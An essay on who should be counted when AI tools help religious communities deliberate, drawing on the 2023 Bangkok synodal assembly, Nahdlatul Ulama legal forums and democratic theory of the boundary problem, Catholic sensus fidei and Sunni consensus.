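# Who counts as the community when AI supports a tradition's moral deliberation

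## What does AI do in a tradition's moral deliberation, and where does membership enter?

A tradition is an argument that a community carries on over generations about how to live and about which texts, practices and people have authority. Catholics argue over how bishops should share decisions with the laity, the members who hold no religious office. Muslims argue over whether Islamic law permits a new kind of contract or medical device. Communities hold these arguments in synods, councils and study circles. In the 2020s, some began using AI in these settings to find passages in old books and to sort and summarise what members have said.

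An AI tool in this role is a *deliberation aid*, which helps members argue and decide without deciding for them. Any such tool takes in some people's contributions and leaves out others'. Its *roster* is the list of people or groups whose contributions it counts.

Two accounts of tradition help explain why nobody can simply look that list up. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described a living tradition as a "historically extended, socially embodied argument", and said the argument is partly about the goods that give the tradition its point. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he wrote that members revise even their basic agreements through conflict with outside critics and with one another. On this view, a Catholic or a Muslim who disputes a settled teaching may be doing what members of a tradition do.

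The anthropologist Talal Asad, writing about Islam in 1986, used the term "discursive tradition" for talk and writing that teach people the correct form and purpose of a practice by linking it to its past and future. He paid more attention to power than MacIntyre did, arguing that orthodoxy exists wherever Muslims have the power to require the practices they consider correct and to exclude or replace others. If he is right, the people a designer would naturally ask for a membership list are usually involved in the dispute over who belongs.

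Helping members deliberate is different from predicting what they would decide. A designer who wanted a prediction might train a model on the tradition's texts and ask it what members would conclude if they had more time and better information. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole in 2004, which he called "coherent extrapolated volition". MacIntyre's work gives a reason to doubt such predictions. He thought that traditions survive their worst crises by developing new concepts, and he argued that nobody can predict a radically new concept, because describing the wheel before its invention amounts to inventing it.

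Real forums can also fail to agree. In August 2026, a legal forum of Nahdlatul Ulama (NU), Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, considered whether a candidate for general chairman needs the blessing of the Rais Aam, NU's highest religious officer. The participants did not agree on a decision, according to Republika's *Forum Bahtsul Masail Bahas Apakah Restu Rais Aam Jadi Syarat Pencalonan Ketum* (2026). An AI forecast of their "real" conclusion would have been another intervention in the leadership dispute.

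*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes that people treat a model's output as a candidate reading, with its sources and the competing readings in view, and that judgement stay with humans who can answer for it. A designer who builds AI to help in this way doesn't have to guess the tradition's conclusions, but someone still has to choose whose readings appear among the candidates.

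### An assembly in Bangkok

The Asian Continental Assembly on Synodality met in Bangkok from 24 to 26 February 2023 as part of the Synod on Synodality, the worldwide consultation Pope Francis opened in 2021 on how the Catholic Church listens and decides. On the last day Clarence Devadass, a priest on the drafting team, told participants that the team had compiled the new draft with "both AI and HI (Human Intelligence)". Reis (2023) reported the remark for Vatican News in *Cardinal Hollerich*, and some Catholics online took it to mean that a chatbot had written the text. The organisers gave a fuller and less alarming account in The Pillar's *How AI helped shape Asia's synod document*.

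Much of the work was done before any software was used. The host, the Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences, has 22 members: 17 bishops' conferences, two synods of Eastern Catholic churches and three associate members. The federation asked each member to answer a Vatican working document in ten pages by 15 January 2023, and 21 did. The *Final Document of the Continental Stage in Asia* reports that most found the time, which included Advent and Christmas, too short. A team of nine (six priests, a woman under religious vows, a layman and a laywoman) divided the reports among themselves and wrote a draft framework.

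In Bangkok the 80 Asian participants discussed that draft in small groups, which the organisers had mixed by country and by state of life. At the end of each session every group submitted a summary through Google Forms. The drafters put the summaries into an AI program, which they did not name, and asked it in plain English to highlight the common themes, identify responses "specific only to one particular group", and give the top priorities. Then they went through the data again themselves to check the output. Devadass told The Pillar that the program did in a couple of minutes what would have taken a couple of hours. He said it sorted well and picked up keywords, but people had to make sure that the result reflected "the mood of the house".

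The Pillar's own claim that such a program removes the potential for human bias in reading many documents goes too far, because people wrote the commands and chose to feed in one summary per group. A view with a single supporter in each of several groups might therefore never reach the program.

The text then went back to the participants twice, first for amendments and additions and then for anything important the team had missed. The groups affirmed the draft unanimously, and the delegates took a vote of confidence in the changes the writers still had to make. The writers finished on 28 February. On 3 March the presidents of the bishops' conferences met online and approved the document, with minor changes, to be sent to Rome. Devadass now heads the federation's synodality office, and in July 2026 he was still recommending AI to the Church as a valuable tool, provided people use it with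 discernment, according to Radio Veritas Asia.

### Boarding schools and the NU forum

Students in Indonesia use AI on books, whereas the Bangkok drafters used it on the words of living people. NU's legal forum, *bahtsul masail* ("examination of problems"), dates back to the organisation's first congress in 1926. Scholars and students debate a question that believers face and reach a ruling based on the *kitab kuning*, the classical Arabic works taught in Islamic boarding schools. Most of these works are from the Shafi'i madhhab, one of the four main Sunni schools of jurisprudence. The questions can be very new. The forum at NU's 2026 congress discussed whether a Muslim may have a chip implanted in the brain, according to Republika's *Bolehkah Tanam Chip Neuralink di Otak?* (2026).

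Boarding schools hold their own forums. Wafiq and Fanani (2026), in *Analisis Efektivitas Pemanfaatan Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) dalam Penelusuran Rujukan Kitab Kuning*, studied one at Al-Rifa'ie 2, a school near Malang in East Java, from January to March 2026. They observed the preparations and interviewed ten people: three *mushahih* (the scholars who validate a ruling), five senior students and two administrators. The school had no policy of using AI, but senior students had started using ChatGPT, Gemini and similar chatbots on their own because preparing for a session could take days.

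A student might ask a chatbot for the passage in *Fathul Qarib*, a short Shafi'i handbook, on the legal status of water already used for ritual washing, along with the commentary and page number. The chatbot answers in 10 to 40 seconds, while a search by hand, in print or in the digital library Maktabah Syamilah, takes 30 to 90 minutes. The student must then check the passage in the source, since chatbots sometimes invent quotations and page numbers, and teachers treat the output only as an "initial map". Students bring the passages they have verified to the forum, where participants debate how the old texts apply to the new case, and the mushahih and the assembled scholars settle the ruling together.

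Wafiq and Fanani put the chatbots' accuracy at 60 to 75 per cent for popular handbooks, and much lower for rare works and for texts in Pegon, a way of writing local languages in Arabic script. They based these figures on observation at one school, without a scored test, and newer models may do better. The gap between popular and rare books is easier to believe than the percentages, because training data contains far more text from and about a book that every school teaches.

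The school's practice follows a ruling that NU scholars made at a national conference in Jakarta, which ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, dates to 18–20 September 2023. Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the commission on current cases, explained at a press conference that Muslims may put religious questions to AI but may not take the answers as a guide to practice, because nobody can yet guarantee that they are true. ANTARA also reported his concern that non-Muslims still produce the systems, which in his view biases the answers. The conference therefore recommended that NU develop its own AI, with content from people authorized to issue fatwas (legal opinions). *Rekam Jejak Munas NU* (2026), an article in the Indonesian outlet Kompas, counts the ruling among the landmarks of NU's national conferences.

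The remedy would change whose texts the AI draws on. A commercial chatbot uses whatever its makers gathered, with no selection by NU scholars, whereas an NU system would draw on authorised scholars. Users would then know who stood behind an answer, but Muslims without recognised authority would contribute little to the material. In Malaysia, Tengku Shahrolnizam and Samsudin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as a Fatwa Assistance Tool*, likewise want religious institutions to control the tool and scholars to keep the final say.

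### Where membership enters

Membership enters these processes at four points: who is invited, whose texts the tool draws on, how the contributions are combined, and who approves the result.

The invitation allowed each bishops' conference to send three delegates to Bangkok, including its president or his stand-in. The 80 Asian participants were 29 cardinals, archbishops and bishops, 28 priests, 5 women under vows, 11 other women and 7 laymen. Ordained men held 57 of the 80 places, although nearly all of the region's Catholics, about 150 million by Reis's figure, are lay. Mainland China had no delegation because its church is outside the federation, though the federation hopes to admit it.

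Even the number of countries is uncertain. The Pillar reported that participants represented 29 countries, while The Tablet reported that delegates came from 23 of 29 member states. The difference may arise because some conferences cover several countries, so a delegate can represent a country without coming from it. The list of 29 territories in the *Final Document* also includes Thailand twice. People enter the NU forums through study and scholarly rank, and Alfian (2022) observes in *Otoritas Agama, Pengalaman Keseharian, dan Peran Ulama Perempuan* that men draft nearly all fatwas in Indonesia.

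At Al-Rifa'ie 2, AI matters most in the choice of texts. An author whose book exists only in a few printed or handwritten copies has almost no chance of appearing in a chatbot's answer, even if a local teacher rates the book highly. In Bangkok the program worked on the groups' own summaries, but if it was a chatbot, its training text could also have influenced what it picked out as a theme. The Pillar took it for a text-sorting system unlike ChatGPT, though the commands that Devadass quoted read like instructions to a chatbot.

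**Combination.** Asking for common themes produces a different picture of an assembly than asking for points that only one group made, and the Bangkok drafters sensibly asked for both. Where they thought the bishops' conferences had left gaps in their reports, they also added subjects by hand from the federation's October 2022 general conference, and they said so in the text.

In Bangkok, the presidents of the bishops' conferences had final approval of the Asian text, and the drafters wrote that the synodal journey "is not a democratic process". In NU circles, the validators and the scholars around them have final approval. Organisers record who these people are. For example, the minutes in FMP3's *Hasil Keputusan Bahtsul Masa`il Ke-XI* (2009), from a forum of women's boarding schools in East Java, open with a list of the validators, drafters and moderator.

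All four points existed before AI. Software helped combine contributions in Bangkok and search for texts at Al-Rifa'ie 2, while officials or scholars kept control of approval in both places. The new difficulty is that no one is named as responsible for a training corpus, and few people outside a drafting team see the wording of the commands given to the AI, although a member who objects to a ruling can still find the validator's name.

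### Membership, voice, vote and authority

Cardinal Mario Grech, who led the synod's secretariat, told the Bangkok assembly that the question was "Who is the Church?" The answer varied across the assembly's own arrangements, because a person can have any one of four things without the others. *Membership* is belonging to the tradition. A *voice* is the chance to add to the record that the tool and the drafters use. A *vote* is a share in the decision to accept or reject the result, and *authority to rule* is the power to make the result official.

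| Person | Membership | Voice | Vote | Authority to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President of a bishops' conference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, jointly, over the Asian text |
| Lay delegate in Bangkok | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the draft | No |
| Catholic at a local consultation | Yes | Yes, through the conference's report | No | No |
| Catholic in mainland China | Yes | No delegation | No | No |
| Non-Catholic at a local consultation | No | Yes | No | No |
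| Senior student at Al-Rifa'ie 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mushahih at Al-Rifa'ie 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the joint decision | Yes, with the other scholars |

A roster settles only who has a voice. That makes some disputes easier to handle, since a drafting team can record what a critic or an outsider thinks without conceding that this person belongs, let alone may rule. But it can also leave people with a voice and very little influence. Some reports from Asia mentioned Catholics who were sceptical about the consultation's purpose and likely outcome, and some dioceses doubted that people in minority settings would have equal influence on the result.

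## Can a general principle settle who should take part?

Suppose a drafting team wants members to decide who takes part, and plans a vote on whether to include people who have left and a branch that broke away. The team must first decide whether to send former members ballots, and that decision already treats them as participants or leaves them out. A preliminary vote on who should get a ballot would need its own list of voters, and that list would need another vote.

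The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the *boundary problem* in a 1983 essay. He argued that democracy is a method groups use to make decisions, so a group has to exist before it can use the method. Every democratic result therefore depends on an earlier decision about who belongs, which nobody made democratically. Whelan hoped that admitting this would moderate the claim that democracy is the only source of legitimate government.

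Disagreement over who should take part can be central to real conflicts. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of Northern Ireland, where a referendum on the territory's future might include only its own residents, the whole United Kingdom, or the Irish Republic as well. A unionist and an Irish nationalist could both be dedicated democrats and still reject each other's choice of electorate.

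The economist Joseph Schumpeter was willing to let every people define itself. He wrote in 1942 that a society with strong religious convictions might disqualify dissenters and still count as a democracy. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that, on this view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, argues that the circularity of voting on who may vote is a problem only for people who treat democracy as just a procedure. People who value democracy because it treats them as equals can ask which electorate serves equality without holding a vote.

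Many religious officials would say that the problem doesn't apply to them, because their authority never came from a vote. A bishop can decide whom to invite to an assembly without consulting an electorate, but his decision settles the matter only for people who accept his office. A branch that left because it rejects the office won't accept his ruling on whether it still belongs.

A principle that picks out the participants without a vote would help both democrats and bishops. Political theorists have mainly discussed three.

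### The people a decision affects

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone affected by a decision, and no one else, should have a say in it. In Arrhenius's example, Icelanders have no claim to a say in what the school board in Waco, Texas, puts in the curriculum, but they do have a complaint if the teachers' hair spray destroys the ozone layer. Existing borders don't reliably show who has such a complaint. If only American citizens counted, they could legitimately vote to hold nuclear tests where the fallout would reach only Mexicans.

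The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), and again in *Democratically Binding* (2011), that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision reaches much further than it seems to. If it covers only the people a decision actually affects, the principle is circular. Who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes, which the principle was supposed to settle. To avoid this circularity, a defender has to count everyone whom any of the options might affect. But the choice of options affects people too. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible agenda would probably affect, which for almost every decision means almost everyone alive.

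Goodin accepts that result as an ideal, though he grants that it may be politically impossible and perhaps even undesirable in the world as it is. He adds that including too many people does no harm, because people with no stake in a question will vote at random and so not affect the outcome. This is true only when there are few of them. Random votes seldom balance exactly, and the typical gap between two sides among *n* random voters is about √*n*. If 400 members favour a reform by 240 to 160, their margin is 80. If a million outsiders then vote at random, their typical gap is about 1,000 votes, and the members' majority prevails only about 53 per cent of the time. The problem would be even worse for a deliberation aid, because people seldom write at random, and a program that looked for common themes would mostly find the outsiders' themes.

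Other theorists disagree about whether the narrower version is tenable. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends counting only the people whom a decision actually affects. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that anyone who accepts it can no longer use the principle to draw a boundary. The circularity is less of a problem for a consultation than it is in theory, because drafters often have two or three proposals before they settle the roster and can ask whom each would affect.

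Another way to limit the principle is to give people influence in proportion to their stakes, as the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have proposed. Song replies that this hardly shrinks the electorate and has startling results, since Latin Americans could deserve more say over some American trade decisions than Americans do. In a tradition debating divorce, spouses who cannot obtain one would have more influence than the judges and scholars, which reformers might welcome but few officials would.

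Whelan objected that the all-affected principle calls for a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies by distinguishing an ideal from a decision method. A utilitarian can believe that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being without calculating well-being before every action. Likewise, a democrat can use the principle to judge institutions without using it to choose the electorate for each decision. Song thinks changing electorates would still do damage, since people would spend their energy on who should have a say and neglect the question itself. Software makes it easy to keep a separate roster for every topic, but it does nothing to prevent disputes over who should be on each one.

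In Robert Nozick's 1974 counterexample, four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. Defenders of the principle usually reply that it applies only within the limits of people's rights. Goodin, in a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022), edited by Paul Bowman, agrees that the choice is hers alone but points out that a vote would have the same result, because each suitor would vote for himself and only the man she chose would get a second vote.

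In a chapter of *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), the philosopher Joseph Carens notes that in the early 1970s the law did not allow her to marry a woman, and that unmarried women faced heavy legal and social penalties. She was free to pick among the suitors, but other people had made the rules that limited her options. Carens's point applies directly to religious marriage law, where a bride's right to refuse a suitor gives her no say over the terms on which she can later leave him.

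Defenders also exempt the rights of groups, such as a university's right to hire its own staff. A tradition could claim the same exemption for its internal affairs. Anyone who grants that claim has to know who the tradition's members are before applying the principle, so the boundary problem remains.

### The people a decision binds

Under the *all-subjected principle*, which seems narrower at first, all and only the people whom a decision binds should have a say. The argument for it starts from autonomy. Someone who coerces you makes you an instrument of their will, and so owes you a justification. Song distinguishes two views of what would justify the coercion. Liberals tend to ask whether you could reasonably reject the rule, while democratic theorists such as Arash Abizadeh require that you had an actual chance to take part in making it.

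Goodin remarks that religiously binding rules bind people of the faith, but the principle still doesn't give a designer an exact membership list, because a rule can bind someone in two senses. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), the political philosopher Laura Valentini distinguishes threatening people with sanctions from simply issuing commands that claim authority over them. A state does both to everyone in its territory, but a tradition may do only one to a given person. Officials may regard a man who stopped practising years ago as bound for life, although nobody will punish him for ignoring them. He gets a say if claimed authority is what matters. A woman who never belonged may need a religious court's permission to divorce, and she gets a say if coercion is what matters.

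Valentini denies that either sense supports a general right to take part. If you insist on entering her flat, she may have the police stop you, even though you had no part in her decision to keep you out. A teacher has authority over an exam her pupils did not help set. A supporter of the principle can answer that people often disagree reasonably about their rights, and that respect requires letting them help settle the disagreement before anyone enforces the result. Valentini doubts that taking part preserves anyone's autonomy in such cases, since those who lose the vote must still obey a rule they think mistaken. She grants that participation can express equal status and give people a sense of ownership. For a religious minority that expects to lose every vote, these may be the main benefits of taking part.

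The principle is also less narrow than it looks. Abizadeh argues that a state coerces foreigners at its border, and so owes them a part in making its border policy. One might reply that foreigners can stay away, while residents can't escape the law. Song answers that most citizens never agreed to their state's power either, because they were born under it, and the same is true of most people in most religious traditions. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the most credible account of being subject to the law has serious difficulties, and suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected.

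Song discusses a compromise from the political theorist David Miller that would let foreigners put their concerns to a legislature through representatives without giving them a vote. Song thinks this falls short of the principle, which would at least give everyone under coercion an equal say in how they participate. The compromise is more promising as a model for a roster, because a roster determines who is heard and leaves voting to other rules.

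To apply the principle to an AI tool, someone also has to ask whether the tool itself binds anyone. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the claim that the people an AI affects should choose its values, because otherwise experts would coerce them through it. They point out that defenders of this claim must first show that an AI's values can coerce its users at all. A deliberation aid probably can't, since members are free to ignore a summary. Coercion begins when a court or council enforces a ruling that relies on the summary. The principle therefore favours including the people the ruling will bind, even those who have never used the software.

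### The people who share an identity

The *affinity principle* reserves a say for people who share national, social or cultural ties. Fewer political theorists defend it than the other two principles, but a tradition's officials may well find it the most natural, since they think their members are a community because they share a faith.

Song's account of solidarity offers the best argument for limiting participation to an established community. People who deliberate have to listen to one another and sometimes give up a position they feel strongly about, hoping that others will do the same next time. Strangers who meet for a single decision have little reason to expect that. Song uses this point to defend the territorial state as the unit of democracy, but leaves open whether solidarity needs a shared culture or only shared principles and institutions.

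Goodin rejects the communitarian view behind the affinity principle because it leads to an absurd conclusion. If theorists must take communities as they find them, nobody could have campaigned in the name of democracy to give the vote to women, the working classes or Aboriginal Australians. Song is less vulnerable to this objection because she puts political equality first and values solidarity as a means to it. Valentini similarly treats affinity as a rough sign that people trust one another enough for democracy to work, and denies that it gives anyone a right to a say.

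The reductio is especially strong inside a tradition, where excluding women from scholarship may be part of the culture that members share. The principle is also hard to apply. Song uses the philosopher Andrew Mason's definition of a community, in which members share values and a way of life and recognise each other as members. This definition doesn't settle whether a convert belongs when half the members recognise them and the other half don't.

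### Valentini's answer: it depends on the practice

Valentini thinks the search for a general principle is a mistake. She separates who should make a decision from how they should make it and what they should decide. Someone who gives money to charity should choose the recipient, because the money is theirs and a gift has to be voluntary. The teacher of a course should set its exam, because this tends to produce fair exams. A university might let a whole department, a small committee, or a committee with outside experts choose a new lecturer. The best arrangement depends on the department, because involving everyone gives more people a stake in the new colleague but can deadlock a divided staff.

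These answers differ because the practices serve different values. Valentini treats democracy as another such arrangement, justified by values such as equality, stability and respect for rights, and better suited to some circumstances than others. It is therefore a mistake to start by asking which electorate is most democratic. Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argue in *The Boundary Problem and the Value of Democracy* that we can't say who should take part until we say what makes democracy valuable. Valentini still finds the all-affected principle useful, mostly as advice on how to decide. For example, a small committee should consider the interests of everyone in the department, even if only its members vote.

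She tests the three principles on her own case. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She believed the American result would affect her more, but being excluded from the referendum troubled her more. Subjection did not clearly explain the difference, since both countries' laws applied to her. Affinity did not either, because she had never minded being unable to vote in British general elections. Her first explanation is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas a worldwide American election is impossible. Her second is that she had moved to Britain on terms that the referendum threatened to change without giving her a vote. She concedes that the second is open to dispute, because member states had always had the right to leave the European Union.

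Her method is useful to a drafting team because different exercises within one tradition have different purposes. If a forum exists to find out what Catholics in Asia worry about, leaving out the sceptics defeats its purpose. If the purpose is to establish what a set of Shafi'i texts permits, the participants have to be able to read the texts. The reason about changed terms is also useful, because someone who married under one set of divorce rules has a special claim to be heard before the tradition replaces those rules.

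Valentini's method works less well when people disagree about the purpose. Members of a university broadly agree that it exists for teaching and research. But MacIntyre described a tradition as an argument partly about its own goods, and a dispute over who should take part is often a dispute over those goods. One faction may believe that a council exists to guard a revealed teaching, and another that it exists to discover what the faithful believe. Each will derive a different list of participants from the method, and it gives a designer no neutral way to choose between them.

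### May a voluntary body choose its own members?

A tradition might answer all these theorists by saying that its membership is its own business. A chess club may refuse an applicant, and outsiders have no right to vote on its admissions. In a 2008 article, the philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman argued that people's freedom to choose whom they marry and whom they worship with includes the freedom to refuse, and he extended that freedom to states that turn away immigrants. Applied to religion, the argument has three steps:

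1. Individuals may choose their associates and refuse others.
2. People who associate freely may exercise this right together.
3. A religious tradition is a body of people who associate freely.

The argument is strong against outsiders. A software company or government that imposed a roster on a church would interfere with its members' freedom to worship and argue with whom they like. Goodin also accepts that democratic authority stops at a private sphere, and he notes, without taking a side, that some theorists extend this protection to associations. But the second step has a gap, because someone has to exercise the right on the body's behalf. If the leaders use it to remove their critics, the critics can reply that they are part of the body too. People who leave to found a branch also have the same freedom as those who stay. The parent body may keep them out of its own council, but freedom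 of association does not let it stop them from using the same scriptures in theirs.

The third step fails for many people, because most members of the older traditions grew up in them rather than joining. Carens's account of citizenship fits them better than the chess club does. States make infants citizens at birth, although infants can neither consent nor vote, because everyone expects them to spend their lives in the society. Carens also argues that adults acquire moral claims by living in a society over time. By analogy, a woman who has prayed, married and raised children in a tradition has claims that a new applicant doesn't have. Defenders of the voluntary model can answer that any adult who stays has in effect consented. That is plausible where leaving is easy, and much less so where a person who leaves would lose her family, home or livelihood.

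The argument from the right to choose one's associates is least plausible under religious family law. In Israel and Lebanon, for example, religious courts handle marriage and divorce for most couples, and the state gives effect to their rulings. A court with that power resembles a public authority more than a club. That right can protect its freedom to choose its clergy or refuse a convert, but not to ignore the people whose marriages it controls.

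### Six test cases

The table shows who would have a claim to take part if a tradition were deciding whether to tighten its rules on marriage and divorce. It uses the narrower all-affected principle, because Goodin's version would include all six people and almost everyone else. The last column shows whether freedom of association would permit the tradition to leave the person out. Valentini's approach has no column because it can't be applied until someone has said what the exercise is for.

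| Person | All-affected | All-subjected | Affinity | May a free association leave them out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of members | Yes, through a guardian | Yes, once adult | Yes, by upbringing | Only until adulthood |
| Convert whose conversion is disputed | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Woman barred from office | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless custom excludes her | Hard to justify if she was born in |
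| Someone who has stopped practising | If the rules still affect their family | If authority counts without enforcement | If they still identify with it | Yes, if they have left |
| Member of a breakaway branch | If the rules affect their marriage | Usually not | Disputed | Yes |
| Non-member spouse bound by the marriage law | Yes | Yes, if a court can enforce it | No | No, if the state enforces the law |

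The principles agree most closely about the child and the woman. None of them requires a small child to take part in person, and all of them allow her to take part once she is an adult. Until then, someone has to speak for her. Goodin notes that a guardian must know the child's interests and be willing to act on them even when the guardian's own interests differ. Parents often fail that standard on divorce and custody, so consulting only them may leave the child's interests unrepresented. The woman has a claim to take part under every principle, and only affinity gives her opponents a way to contest it. Her exclusion from office affects her authority to rule, but is not by itself a reason to deny her a voice.

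Whether the person who has stopped practising and the member of the branch should take part depends largely on facts that a drafting team can check, such as whether the rule affects them. A rule against recognising the branch's weddings affects its members wherever they now worship, but a rule about fees in the parent body's own courts may not.

The principles conflict most over the spouse. She doesn't share the faith, so affinity excludes her, but the law may decide whether she can remarry and who brings up her children. If she married under the old rules, she can also make Valentini's complaint about changed terms. Giving her a voice, without membership or a vote, would be a small burden on the tradition compared with what she may lose from the ruling.

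Two of the principles cannot settle whether the convert should take part, because members who accept his conversion will say that he shares their identity and that their marriage law binds him, while members who reject it will deny both. If the second group prevails, the tradition may declare his marriage void, which would affect him more than almost anyone else. The all-affected principle is therefore the only one that lets a drafting team include him without first deciding whether he converted.

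## How do traditions themselves decide whose judgement counts?

None of the principles from political theory settles whether the disputed convert belongs, but his tradition may have its own rule. Catholics, Muslims and Jews have long argued over how much the judgement of ordinary believers counts compared with that of bishops, jurists and rabbis. A designer who used a tradition's own rules to decide whom to include would not have to impose an outsider's theory of democracy on it.

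### Catholicism: the sense of the faith

Catholic theologians hold that baptism gives people an instinct for recognising true Christian teaching, called the *sensus fidei* (sense of the faith). The Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) taught that the faithful as a whole cannot err in belief when all of them agree, from the bishops to the last lay person. This makes their agreement evidence of what the Church has received from the apostles, so the bishops need to know whose agreement to look for.

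The International Theological Commission's *Sensus Fidei in the Life of the Church* (2014), by a panel of theologians who advise the Vatican, gives six conditions for taking part:

1. active participation in the life of the Church, including prayer, Mass and confession
2. attentive listening to scripture
3. acceptance that reason has a proper role in faith
4. willingness to heed the magisterium, which is the teaching authority of the pope and bishops
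5. holiness, which includes humility
6. a concern to build up the Church and not divide it

Formal membership alone does not meet the first condition, so a baptised Catholic who never goes to Mass fails it. A regular churchgoer who rejects the Church's teaching on contraception may fail it too, because the commission presumes that people who participate in the Church's life accept its teaching on faith and morals.

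The commission also refuses to equate the sense of the faith with majority opinion in a poll. Democratic governments take their power from the people, so they have to find out what the people think. Catholics believe the Church received its structure from Christ, so a majority of its members has no comparable power over it. Opinion also changes with the mood of a time or place, and a minority has often kept the faith better than the majority. The Franciscans, for example, began as a small group that some bishops distrusted.

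The commission also grants that ordinary believers have sometimes preserved the truth when most bishops did not. John Henry Newman, the English theologian and later cardinal, argued in 1859 that this happened in the fourth century, when the laity kept believing in the divinity of Christ while many bishops wavered. If neither a majority of believers nor a majority of bishops is reliable, someone has to judge which opinions express the faith, and the commission gives that task to the magisterium.

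Newman also explained why a bishop might consult people whose verdict does not bind him. He compared it to a doctor consulting a patient's pulse, which is different from asking for advice. The commission similarly says that when the magisterium defines a doctrine, it consults the faithful to find out what they believe, whereas bishops may ask for advice on pastoral questions and matters of government. Popes asked for the first kind of consultation before they defined the Immaculate Conception in 1854 and the Assumption of Mary in 1950. A deliberation aid would need different material for each purpose, since a survey can establish what people believe, but advice is of little use without the reasons.

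The commission's historical examples are hard to reconcile with its first condition. In about 306 a council at Elvira, in Spain, forbade clergy and laity to charge interest on loans. By 1830 Pope Pius VIII was telling a French bishop not to disturb people who charged it. The commission attributes the change partly to a new awareness among lay people in business. Many of them presumably gained that awareness by lending at interest while the Church still condemned it, so a list limited to people who accepted the moral teaching of their day would have excluded them.

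### What the Synod on Synodality changed

The organisers of the 2021–2024 synod wanted to hear from far more people. Their handbook, the Synod of Bishops' *For a Synodal Church* (2021), describes the shared sense of the faith as belonging to all the baptised together. The organisers asked dioceses to take special care to involve people who might be left out, including refugees, the poor and Catholics who rarely or never practise. They also wanted participants to hear from people who had left the practice of the faith, followers of other religions and people with no religion.

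The organisers counted Catholics who "never practice their faith" among the main participants, and people who have "left the practice of the faith" among the other voices worth hearing. A designer would struggle to tell which group a given person belonged to. The two texts could be reconciled if a bishop may listen to a lapsed Catholic without treating her opinion as evidence of the faith, but the organisers did not divide participants that way.

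Parishes and other groups sent their views to the diocese, which summarised them for the bishops' conference, and the conference wrote its own summary for Rome. The organisers asked for summaries that included views held by only a few people, and warned against treating the synod as a parliament in which one side must defeat the other. When Pope Francis revised the law on synods in 2018, the Catholic Herald had feared that under this arrangement bishops would filter the views of the faithful at least as much as they passed them on. The Synod of Bishops' *How to be a missionary synodal Church* (2024) reports that a further consultation before the 2024 session drew replies from most bishops' conferences and observations from almost 200 groups and individuals. The paper also states that it is not the report of a sociological survey.

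Francis also changed who could vote. Lay people had previously attended as "auditors", without a vote. In April 2023 he announced that 70 non-bishops, half of them women, would vote at the assembly that October, according to Cernuzio (2023), in *Synod*. Regional bodies of bishops and the Eastern Catholic patriarchs would propose 140 names, from which the pope would choose the 70, including priests and deacons as well as lay people. Federations of religious orders elected another five women and five men, which brought the share of non-bishops to about 21 per cent. The final list had 364 voters, including the pope, and 54 of them (about 15 per cent) were women, according to the USCCB's *Pope appoints hundreds to attend Synod of Bishops on Synodality*.

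Some Catholics feared that the synod would become a body ruled by majorities. *A Synodal Church in Mission* (2023), the Synod of Bishops' report of the first session, mentions this fear but also suggests that opposition can conceal a fear of losing power and privileges. Supporters of the process explained their critics this way, so a program that summarised the critics' views in those terms would be taking a side.

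In October 2024 the synod's members voted separately on each of the final document's 155 paragraphs, and every paragraph passed with more than two-thirds of the vote, as America (2024) reported. Popes had almost always responded to a synod with a document of their own, but Francis approved the assembly's text and declared it part of his ordinary teaching. Lay members had therefore voted on a text that became papal teaching, though only because the pope gave it that status.

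That final document, also titled *For a Synodal Church*, calls a bishop's authority to decide "inviolable" but sets limits on it. A bishop may not ignore a direction that emerges from a proper consultation, and he should explain himself if he departs from it. The synod's members asked for a review of the phrase "merely consultative" in canon law, the Church's legal code. They also wanted the responsible authority to identify whom to consult, including people with relevant expertise and people the matter affects. This resembles the all-affected principle, as does a maxim the medieval Church took from Roman law, that what affects everyone should be discussed and approved by everyone. In the synod's version, however, a bishop decides whom a matter affects.

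A deliberation aid that followed the commission's conditions would count the judgement of practising Catholics who accept the Church's teaching, and leave the bishops to judge which of their opinions were authentic. If it followed the handbook, it would take contributions from all the baptised and from anyone else who wanted to help. In both cases a small body, mostly bishops, would vote, and the pope would make the final decision.

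### Sunni Islam: consensus

In classical Sunni theory, law has four sources: the Qur'an, the example of the Prophet Muhammad, consensus (*ijma*) and reasoning by analogy. The authority of consensus is based largely on a saying attributed to the Prophet, that his community will never agree on an error. Jurists have disagreed about who makes up the community for this purpose. The Al-Islam.org entry *Ijma* lists four answers: the first generation of Muslims, the first three generations, the jurists and scholars, or all Muslims, including laypeople.

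Al-Ghazali, a Persian jurist and theologian who died in 1111, defined consensus as the agreement of Muhammad's community on a religious matter. The DUAI's *Ijma The Impenetrable Fortress of Islamic Law* (2023) recounts critics' objection that the community includes every Muslim until the Day of Judgement, so nobody could ever observe it agreeing. Al-Ghazali answered that agreement among the Muslims alive at one time is enough, even if it lasts only an instant. Al-Amidi, a jurist who died in 1233, objected that in an age with no competent jurists, the definition would turn any agreement among untrained people into law.

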